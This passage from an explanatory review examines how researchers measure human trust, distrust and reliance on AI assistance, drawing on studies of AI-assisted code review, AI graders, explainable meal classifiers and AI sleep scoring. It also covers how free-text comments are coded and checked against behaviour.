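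The next step is to check whether the items in each group are consistent. Researchers usually do this with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items that vary by similar amounts and have an average correlation of *r* with one another, it is:

alpha = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Alpha was 0.98 for cognitive trust and 0.96 for affective trust. Both values imply an average correlation of about 0.73 between items. Alpha rises with the number of items, because the quirks of individual items tend to cancel out. Three items with the same average correlation would give an alpha of 0.89. Alpha can't be calculated for a single item, so researchers have to judge its reliability in other ways, such as by asking it again later.

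Consistent items can still measure the wrong thing. Answers to eighteen questions about how attractive a screen looks might correlate strongly yet reveal nothing about trust. Researchers therefore also test a scale's validity, for example by checking whether its scores are related to other measures of trust, or whether people rate a reliable AI higher than an unreliable one.

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often is a 12-item scale designed for automation more than 20 years ago. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested it on 1,485 people who watched examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. It worked acceptably only with its seven positive items as a measure of trust and its five negative items as a separate measure of distrust, contrary to its makers' assumption that distrust is the opposite of trust.

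Averaging trust and distrust answers can hide differences between technicians. Suppose a technician relies on the AI for obvious arousals but is suspicious of it elsewhere, and gives 5 out of 7 on every trust and distrust item. Many researchers would reverse the distrust answers, turning each 5 into a 3, and average all 12 items to get 4.2. A technician with no opinion who answers 4 throughout would get 4.0. The two scores are almost the same, although only the first technician is likely to double-check the AI's work.

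Scharowski and colleagues cite a review reporting that only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measure distrust. This is a serious gap for scorers, because a good scorer should distrust some AI suggestions.

### More trust, but not more agreement

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) measured trust with a seven-item scale and also recorded what participants did. All 34 participants had programming experience, and about half worked as developers. Each participant had help from GPT-4o in deciding whether to accept or reject nine real changes to a collection of Python programs.

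Each participant used three displays, and used each display for three code changes. The first showed only the AI's recommendation to accept or reject. The second added a list of reasons that averaged 320 words. The third also highlighted the relevant code, and participants could move the cursor over a highlight to read a more detailed explanation.

| | Recommendation only | Reasons added | Reasons and highlighted code added |
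|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |

Participants trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanation, but they agreed with it most when it gave only a list of reasons, the middle level of explanation. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences remain significant. Participants trusted the AI more with the fullest explanation than with none, and they agreed with it more with the list of reasons than with none. Agreement fell from 89.2% with the list to 77.5% with the fullest explanation, but this is a difference of 12 of 102 decisions and could be due to chance.

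Gao and colleagues hypothesize that a detailed explanation makes the AI seem more credible but also gives people more to object to. They add that such disagreement may mean people are judging better when to trust the AI. In this experiment, however, all the AI's recommendations matched the project's real decision, so every disagreement counted as an error. If the fullest explanation did make people more critical, it made them reject more good advice. The experiment did not test whether they would also reject more bad advice.

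Participants also rated the AI as more reliable when it explained more, although its recommendations were equally accurate under all three displays. Explanations can therefore raise trust in an AI without making it more trustworthy.

The scale may have missed people's wariness. It originally had an eighth item, "I am wary of the AI", but Gao and colleagues left it out because an earlier validation study had found that the scale fitted the data better without it. Scharowski and colleagues' results suggest that the item fitted poorly because wariness is part of distrust, which is distinct from low trust. Without that item, the study cannot show whether the fullest explanation made people both more trusting and more wary. If it did, that would help explain why they trusted the AI most with that display but did not agree with it most.

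Gao and colleagues also disclose a flaw in how their software assigned code changes to displays. It shuffled the code changes by sorting them with random comparisons, each in effect a coin toss, which does not make every order equally likely. Three items, for example, have six possible orders, and no fixed number of coin tosses can give each order exactly one chance in six. Some code changes therefore appeared with certain displays more often than they should have.

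Every participant still judged one easy, one medium and one hard change with each display, which limits the problem. But some of the difference between displays may come from the code changes themselves. If a change on which people tended to disagree with the AI appeared unusually often with the fullest explanation, agreement would be lower for that display for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The flaw matters most for the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, where the evidence was already weak.

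### Students who learn how accurate their grader is

People who receive scores can have different reasons for accepting AI than scorers do. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 155 students in an introductory programming course. The students described in plain English what short pieces of code do, and GPT-4 graded their answers and gave written feedback.

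The 81 students in the transparent group first read that the grader was about as accurate as human graders, that it evaluated overall meaning instead of searching for keywords, and that it was occasionally wrong. They then took a short quiz on this. Each exercise also showed how accurate the grader had been on earlier students' answers to that question, and how many answers it had been tested on. The other 74 students learned only that an AI was grading them.

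Afterwards, the students rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Grader's record disclosed | Not disclosed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I am satisfied with my experience of the grader | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

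Disclosure raised perceived accuracy but not students' willingness to have the AI grade an exam. The first result is tentative because Orgill and colleagues compared the groups on nine statements. If disclosure affected none of them and the answers were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The students had also just read that the grader was accurate and answered questions about it, so some may have repeated what they had learned instead of judging their own grades.

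Both groups were fairly willing to have the AI grade their exams. Orgill and colleagues point out that students in this course could already ask staff to correct the usual automatic grader's mistakes. Students who can appeal a wrong grade may not need to believe that the grader is very accurate, whereas a sleep technician who has to answer for the final score may need to.

This form of transparency also differs from the explanations in the sleep and code-review studies. The accuracy figure showed how accurate the AI grader had been on a question, but not why it gave a particular grade, so students could not tell from the figure whether the AI had misjudged their own answer.

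### When people prefer the display that misleads them

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness alongside measures of behavior. They warn that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, which fits the weak correlation between trust and agreement in the student-dropout experiment.

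People can even give higher ratings to the worse of two displays. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 75% of the meals. It explained its answers for half of the meals by listing the ingredients it had recognized, and for the other half by showing four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. Sixty-five people used both kinds of explanation.

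| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Preferred this version overall | 63% | 37% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the list of ingredients, but they caught more of the AI's errors when they saw photographs of similar meals, so a designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the less effective option. For instance, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the photographs of fries made the mistake easy to see.

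The ratings sometimes matched performance. Compared with a recommendation alone, explanations raised both trust, from 3.17 to 3.56, and accuracy, from 68% to 74%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The ratings were misleading when the AI made a mistake, which is when a human scorer is most needed. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance, not to replace them.

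Preferences also depended on what people had to do with the explanations. In another experiment, 183 people used them to predict the AI's answers, and this time they trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals (3.55, versus 3.40 for the list). Eleven others made their own decisions about the meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them also preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that both tasks made people study the explanations more closely than they otherwise would have, and that this changed which ones they preferred.

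The sleep technicians also had to engage with the explanations, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how they would feel on an ordinary shift. A laboratory trying the software could ask them again after a month of routine use and compare their answers with how often they still opened the explanations.

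## What free-text comments can and cannot show

The ratings show that the sleep technicians preferred the transparent display, but not how they used it. Their written comments offer more detail, and Kraft and colleagues conclude from them that explanations "stimulate critical reflection rather than blind acceptance". Testing that claim requires looking at the questions the technicians were answering, and it helps to know how researchers usually turn written comments into evidence.

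### From comments to themes

The wording of a question affects the answers. Orgill and colleagues asked students for a positive experience with the AI grader, a negative one, ways the grader could help them learn, and any other comments. A student who answers the first request has to find something to praise, even if they disliked the grader, so the number of compliments can't measure how satisfied the class was.

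Researchers then usually *code* the answers. A code is a short label, such as "improved readability", and a codebook defines each one. Related codes form a theme. Two or more people should label the same answers independently, because their disagreements show which definitions are unclear.

In the code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, 34 participants each had to give a written reason for each of nine decisions, producing 306 reasons. Three coders read a random tenth of these without fixed labels and drafted a codebook. Their agreement was below 0.6 when they tried it on another tenth, so they revised it. They reached about 0.75 on a third sample and then coded the rest, including the reasons from the first two samples. Agreement over all 306 was 0.76.

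These values are Krippendorff's alpha, the same measure that showed how little the sleep technicians agreed. Its formula is:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two coders read 100 comments and each applies the code "readability" to 20 of them. If they applied it at random, they would disagree on about 32 comments. If they actually disagree on eight, alpha is 1 − 8/32, or 0.75, although they agree on 92% of the comments.

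An overall alpha of 0.76 can hide much poorer agreement on rare codes. If two coders each apply "agrees with the AI" to three of 100 comments, and only one of these is the same, they disagree on four comments. Chance alone would produce about six disagreements, so alpha for that code is only about 0.31, even though the coders agree on 96% of the comments. Gao and colleagues call their own alpha acceptable but tentative, since many researchers want at least 0.80. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the coders had understood the writers, because they could all misread a comment in the same way.

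How to interpret a theme count depends on whether the researchers counted reasons, comments or people, since one comment can contain several reasons and one person can write many comments. Gao and colleagues report that readability made up 13% of all coded reasons, but they also report 24% for improved readability and 21% for reduced readability. These percentages must have different denominators, so a reader who treated them as shares of the same total would misjudge the importance of readability.

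### The reasons programmers gave

About 55% of the coded reasons were about how easy the code would be to maintain, and readability was the most common specific reason. Correctness came second and was the reason participants gave most often for overruling the AI. Only 3.4% of the reasons referred to the AI.

The table shows how these references were spread across the three displays, each of which covered 102 decisions.

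| | Recommendation only | Reasons added | Reasons and highlighted code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's recommendation | 68 | 91 | 79 |
| References to the AI's recommendation | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Comments with no specific reason | 13 | 9 | 8 |

No participants mentioned the recommendations that came without reasons in their comments, and Gao and colleagues suggest that they may have distrusted or ignored them. But a bare "accept" or "reject" also gives people no reasoning to cite. Someone could have followed the recommendation and still written about the code, because the comment box asked for a reason.

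The comments probably understate the AI's influence when it gave reasons. Participants agreed with the AI 23 more times when they saw a list of reasons than when they saw only the recommendation, but only nine comments from those shown the list mentioned the AI. Participants may have noticed a problem because the AI listed it, then given it as their own reason. One participant who saw the fullest explanation praised a change for its error handling, clearer naming and type hints, topics that often appeared in the AI's reviews. The participant could have been describing their own reading of the code, paraphrasing the AI's review, or both.

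All the comments that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from people who saw the fullest explanation. This fits the idea that detailed reasons give people more to question. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation to reject the change, and accepted the change. The comment is clear evidence of critical reflection, but the decision counted as an error, as did every disagreement with the AI in this study.

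Having to give a reason may itself have made participants reflect more on their decisions, much as a cognitive forcing function might. Gao and colleagues made the comment box compulsory after a pilot in which some of the five participants finished so quickly that they seemed to be reviewing superficially. The box appeared with all three displays, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them. But its effect may have differed between displays, because participants who saw the AI's reasons could reuse them, while the others had to think of their own. The box did not slow everyone down, since one person in the main study finished all nine reviews in just over four minutes.

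Asking people for a rating may affect their decisions less than asking for a written comment. In *Adjust for Trust*, people who rated their trust during the task were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who did not. Over-reliance was also similar in the two groups, at 34.8% and 37.2%. However, choosing a number takes less thought than writing a reason, so this result does not show that a compulsory comment box is harmless.

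### Did explanations make the sleep technicians reflect?

Kraft and colleagues planned a thematic analysis of the technicians' comments, but their results are quotations arranged by topic, without a codebook, theme counts or a measure of agreement between coders. They also published all the answers, each under its question, so readers can check the quotations in context.

Five of the answers describe some kind of second thought:

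| Comment | Subject of the question | Use in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| "it supports and you take a closer look at it again" | Whether explanations helped with validation | Quoted as a sign of more thorough checking |
| "One actually gets influenced and questions one's decisions again" | Whether AI help should come from the start or after a first pass | Quoted as a sign of more thorough checking |
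| "Checked own decision again when no arousal was given" | Whether the opaque AI influenced decisions | Not quoted |
| "you reflect on your evaluation again and possibly correct yourself again" | The AI's low detection threshold | Not quoted |
| "I thought about why the blackbox might have marked this" | How the technician's approach differed between working alone and using each display | Quoted in part, as a comment about trust |

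Only the remark about taking a closer look clearly credits the explanations. The remark about questioning one's decisions followed a question about timing. Its writer may have had the explanations in mind, because the question also covered whether the preferred timing depended on the display, and Kraft and colleagues report that this person preferred the transparent AI. But the comment could equally mean that any AI help makes a scorer think again, or even that early help influences people too much.

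The two comments that the paper does not quote weaken its claim. One technician reported rechecking a decision while using the opaque display, when the AI had suggested nothing. Another linked reflection to the low threshold, which produced many false suggestions in both displays. Doubtful suggestions may have made this person think again, whether or not the display gave reasons for them.

The last comment in the table also reads differently in full. The technician was describing how their approach had differed, and Kraft and colleagues left out the opening words, "Not at all, except that". The technician went on to say that they had wondered why the opaque AI made a suggestion and had looked up the reason when using the transparent one. In both cases, they then decided who was right, "as always". The full comment describes someone who questioned the AI with both displays.

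Other answers suggest that explanations sometimes made technicians more willing to accept what the AI had marked. One called the explanation "the confirmation for me". Another said work went much faster with the transparent AI because "you can rely very much on the AI having marked everything important". That is close to the blind acceptance that explanations are supposed to prevent. This technician did work 1.5 times as fast with the transparent display when help was available from the start, but took about twice as long with it in quality control.

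The comments show that some technicians remembered thinking again after they saw the AI's suggestions, but not that this happened more often when the suggestions came with explanations. The published answers don't identify their writers, so the five comments in the table could have come from five people or from one.

### What "95% correctly marked" might mean

Kraft and colleagues also list seven comments that they say connect trust or confidence directly to explanations. Four of them answered the question of whether explanations helped with validation, so the connection was already in the question. The first comment listed, "95% correctly marked", answered the question about the detection threshold and has no evident connection to explanations.

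The 95% comment came from HU-5, the technician who marked far more arousals than anyone else. Kraft and colleagues take the comment, together with HU-5's poor results, as a strong sign of misplaced trust. HU-5 accepted nearly every suggestion, which supports that view, but the comment is ambiguous. If HU-5 meant that 95% of the AI's suggestions were correct, the figure was far too high. On the two quality-control recordings, only 35% of the suggestions matched the consensus and 62% matched the clinical standard. But if HU-5 meant that the AI had found 95% of the arousals, the figure was almost exactly right by the consensus (73 of 76, or 96%) and somewhat too high by the clinical standard (81%). A follow-up question could have settled which HU-5 meant.

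### Complaints and errors that one person can reveal

The comments are better evidence about how people used the display and what was wrong with it. One technician used the explanations to look at signals that did not fit on the main screen, which has little to do with understanding the AI. Another missed having the confidence trace and threshold line with the opaque display. A third wrote that the AI had been right about an arousal because of leg movements that the technician had overlooked. The usefulness ratings could not have distinguished these benefits.

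Technicians also reported that the AI mistakenly marked arousals while the patient was awake and sometimes placed them too close together, without enough sleep in between. A researcher can check such a report against the recording, so it is valuable even if only one person makes it. Kraft and colleagues propose additional processing to remove suggestions made while the patient is awake.

Although the average rating for plausibility was high, the comments show that at least one technician noticed the mismatch between the AI's most important signals and the clinical rules. One technician wrote that the AI used very different data from what a human scorer normally looks at. Another answer asked the developers to give more weight to changes in brain waves.

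Single comments are a poor guide to what most technicians want. One technician asked for a setting to control how strict the AI is, but in the questionnaire six of the eight opposed an adjustable threshold. The absence of a comment is also hard to interpret in such a small group. If one in five technicians would mention a certain problem, there is still a 17% chance that none of eight would do so.

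### Students' comments about a grader with a known record

Orgill and colleagues had enough comments to compare themes between groups. Of the 81 students who learned about the grader's accuracy, 53 commented, as did 44 of the 74 who did not learn about it. Two researchers discussed two sets of ten comments before coding the rest, and settled their six disagreements by talking them through.

| Theme | Question | Grader's record disclosed | Not disclosed |
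|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized feedback | Positive experience | 24 (45%) | 21 (48%) |
| Accurate | Positive experience | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Too strict | Negative experience | 14 (26%) | 13 (30%) |
| Unclear | Negative experience | 10 (19%) | 6 (14%) |
| Bad feedback loop | Negative experience | 6 (11%) | 1 (2%) |
| Personalized feedback | Usefulness for learning | 28 (53%) | 18 (41%) |
| Fast feedback | Usefulness for learning | 20 (38%) | 13 (30%) |

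Disclosure raised students' ratings of the grader's accuracy, but hardly anyone in either group mentioned accuracy as a positive experience. Students wrote mostly about getting immediate feedback specific to their answers. Disclosure may therefore have changed the accuracy ratings without affecting what students cared about most, which would fit the finding that their willingness to let the AI grade exams did not change.

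Most of the differences between the groups are small. Even the gap for "bad feedback loop" could be due to chance (p is about 0.12 by Fisher's exact test), and that theme is one of dozens.

The paper also discusses students who trusted the grader for practice but wanted a person to check real grades. Their concern is reasonable, but few comments raised it. Under "other comments", the researchers coded three students as mistrusting AI and two as wanting its grades verified. A theme can get its own subsection because it is interesting, so readers need the counts to know how common it was.

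Orgill and colleagues conclude tentatively that transparency made students more willing to comment. Students in the transparent group wrote more on three of the four questions, but the difference was significant only for "other comments", where they averaged 34 characters compared with 13 in the other group (p = 0.043). About half of each group had nothing to add there, so a few long answers could account for much of the gap. The statement and quiz about the grader also gave the transparent group more to write about. Orgill and colleagues also state that the other group had more negative things to say, but the average length of negative comments was almost identical (66 characters in the transparent group and 65 in the other).

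### What writers leave out or do not know

People may soften criticism when they know the researchers will read it, and the moderator's presence could have influenced the sleep technicians' comments as well as their ratings. One technician said they would take part in a similar study again but added that "crucial is who guides you through the study", which suggests that the moderator affected at least one person's experience.

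Translation can add further uncertainty. Kraft and colleagues translated the answers from German and lightly edited the ones they quoted. In one quotation, a technician says that the explanation "partially convinced me to score an arousal". If the original word was *teilweise*, the technician may have meant that the explanation was partly convincing, or that it was convincing in some cases. Those are different effects on the technician, and readers can't tell from the published English which one was meant.

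Even honest and careful commenters may not know what influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products after reading a description, then again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading some of the reviews themselves. Half of the participants saw the summaries before the reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to be positive or negative. On average, a summary moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 points in the expected direction on a five-point scale.

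Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their ratings more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate how much they rely on AI. However, helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, since someone can be swayed by a summary they recognize as unhelpful. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring separately whether people recognized the AI's influence and how much their decisions changed.

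In online studies, the participant may not have written the comment. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded typing and pasting in a survey of 250 people about drones. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific of using AI for their written answers, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm these suspicions. However, the suspect answers to one open question typically covered four themes, compared with one in the other answers.

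This difference can distort theme counts. If 8% of participants submit four themes each and everyone else submits one, the 8% supply about a quarter of all the themes (0.32 of 1.24 per participant). *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns that such answers can also sound reflective without describing any real experience. This is especially a problem for researchers who treat thoughtful comments as evidence of critical reflection. The sleep technicians worked under observation, so they probably wrote their own answers. But Gao and colleagues recruited through Prolific and required 306 written reasons, so participants may have used an AI other than the study's own to write a few of them.

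### How to match comments to behavior

A comment becomes much stronger evidence when researchers can compare it with what the same person did. For a study of arousal scoring, the procedure could be:

1. Before the study, the researchers list the actions that would count as reflection, such as returning to an earlier mark or opening another signal before accepting a suggestion.
2. After a random sample of decisions, the software asks a neutral question, such as "What did you look at before you decided?" The wording is the same for both displays. The software asks nothing after the other decisions, and some technicians never see the question, so the researchers can check whether asking changes behavior.
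3. The software stores each answer in its original language, along with the exact question, the display, the time and an anonymous code for the technician.
4. Two coders label the answers without knowing which display the technician used or whether the decision was correct. The researchers first remove any words that would reveal the display, and they report agreement separately for each important code.
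5. The researchers then match each answer to the log of that decision.

The software would need to log the technician's first mark, the AI's suggestion, the final mark, the time taken and any explanation the technician opened. The comments from the sleep study show what such a log could test:

| A technician writes that they... | The log would support this if they... | The log would contradict this if they... |
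|---|---|---|
| Looked more closely because of an explanation | Opened it and then examined the signals before deciding | Never opened it, or accepted the suggestion immediately afterwards |
| Rechecked their own marks | Returned to those marks, whether or not they changed them | Never went back |
| Relied on the AI to find everything important | Skipped the unshaded stretches | Read those stretches at their usual pace |

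A supported comment doesn't show that reflection improved the score. To show that, the researchers need to count responses to correct and wrong suggestions separately, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The comparison should also treat each technician as one unit, because a hundred comments from eight people are a sample of eight.

Kraft and colleagues could already do part of this check, because they recorded the screen and sound during the sessions and let technicians rate their confidence in each mark on a five-level scale. The recordings could show whether the technician who reported rechecking a decision with the opaque AI actually returned to it. A changed confidence rating could show that a technician had reconsidered a mark without changing it.
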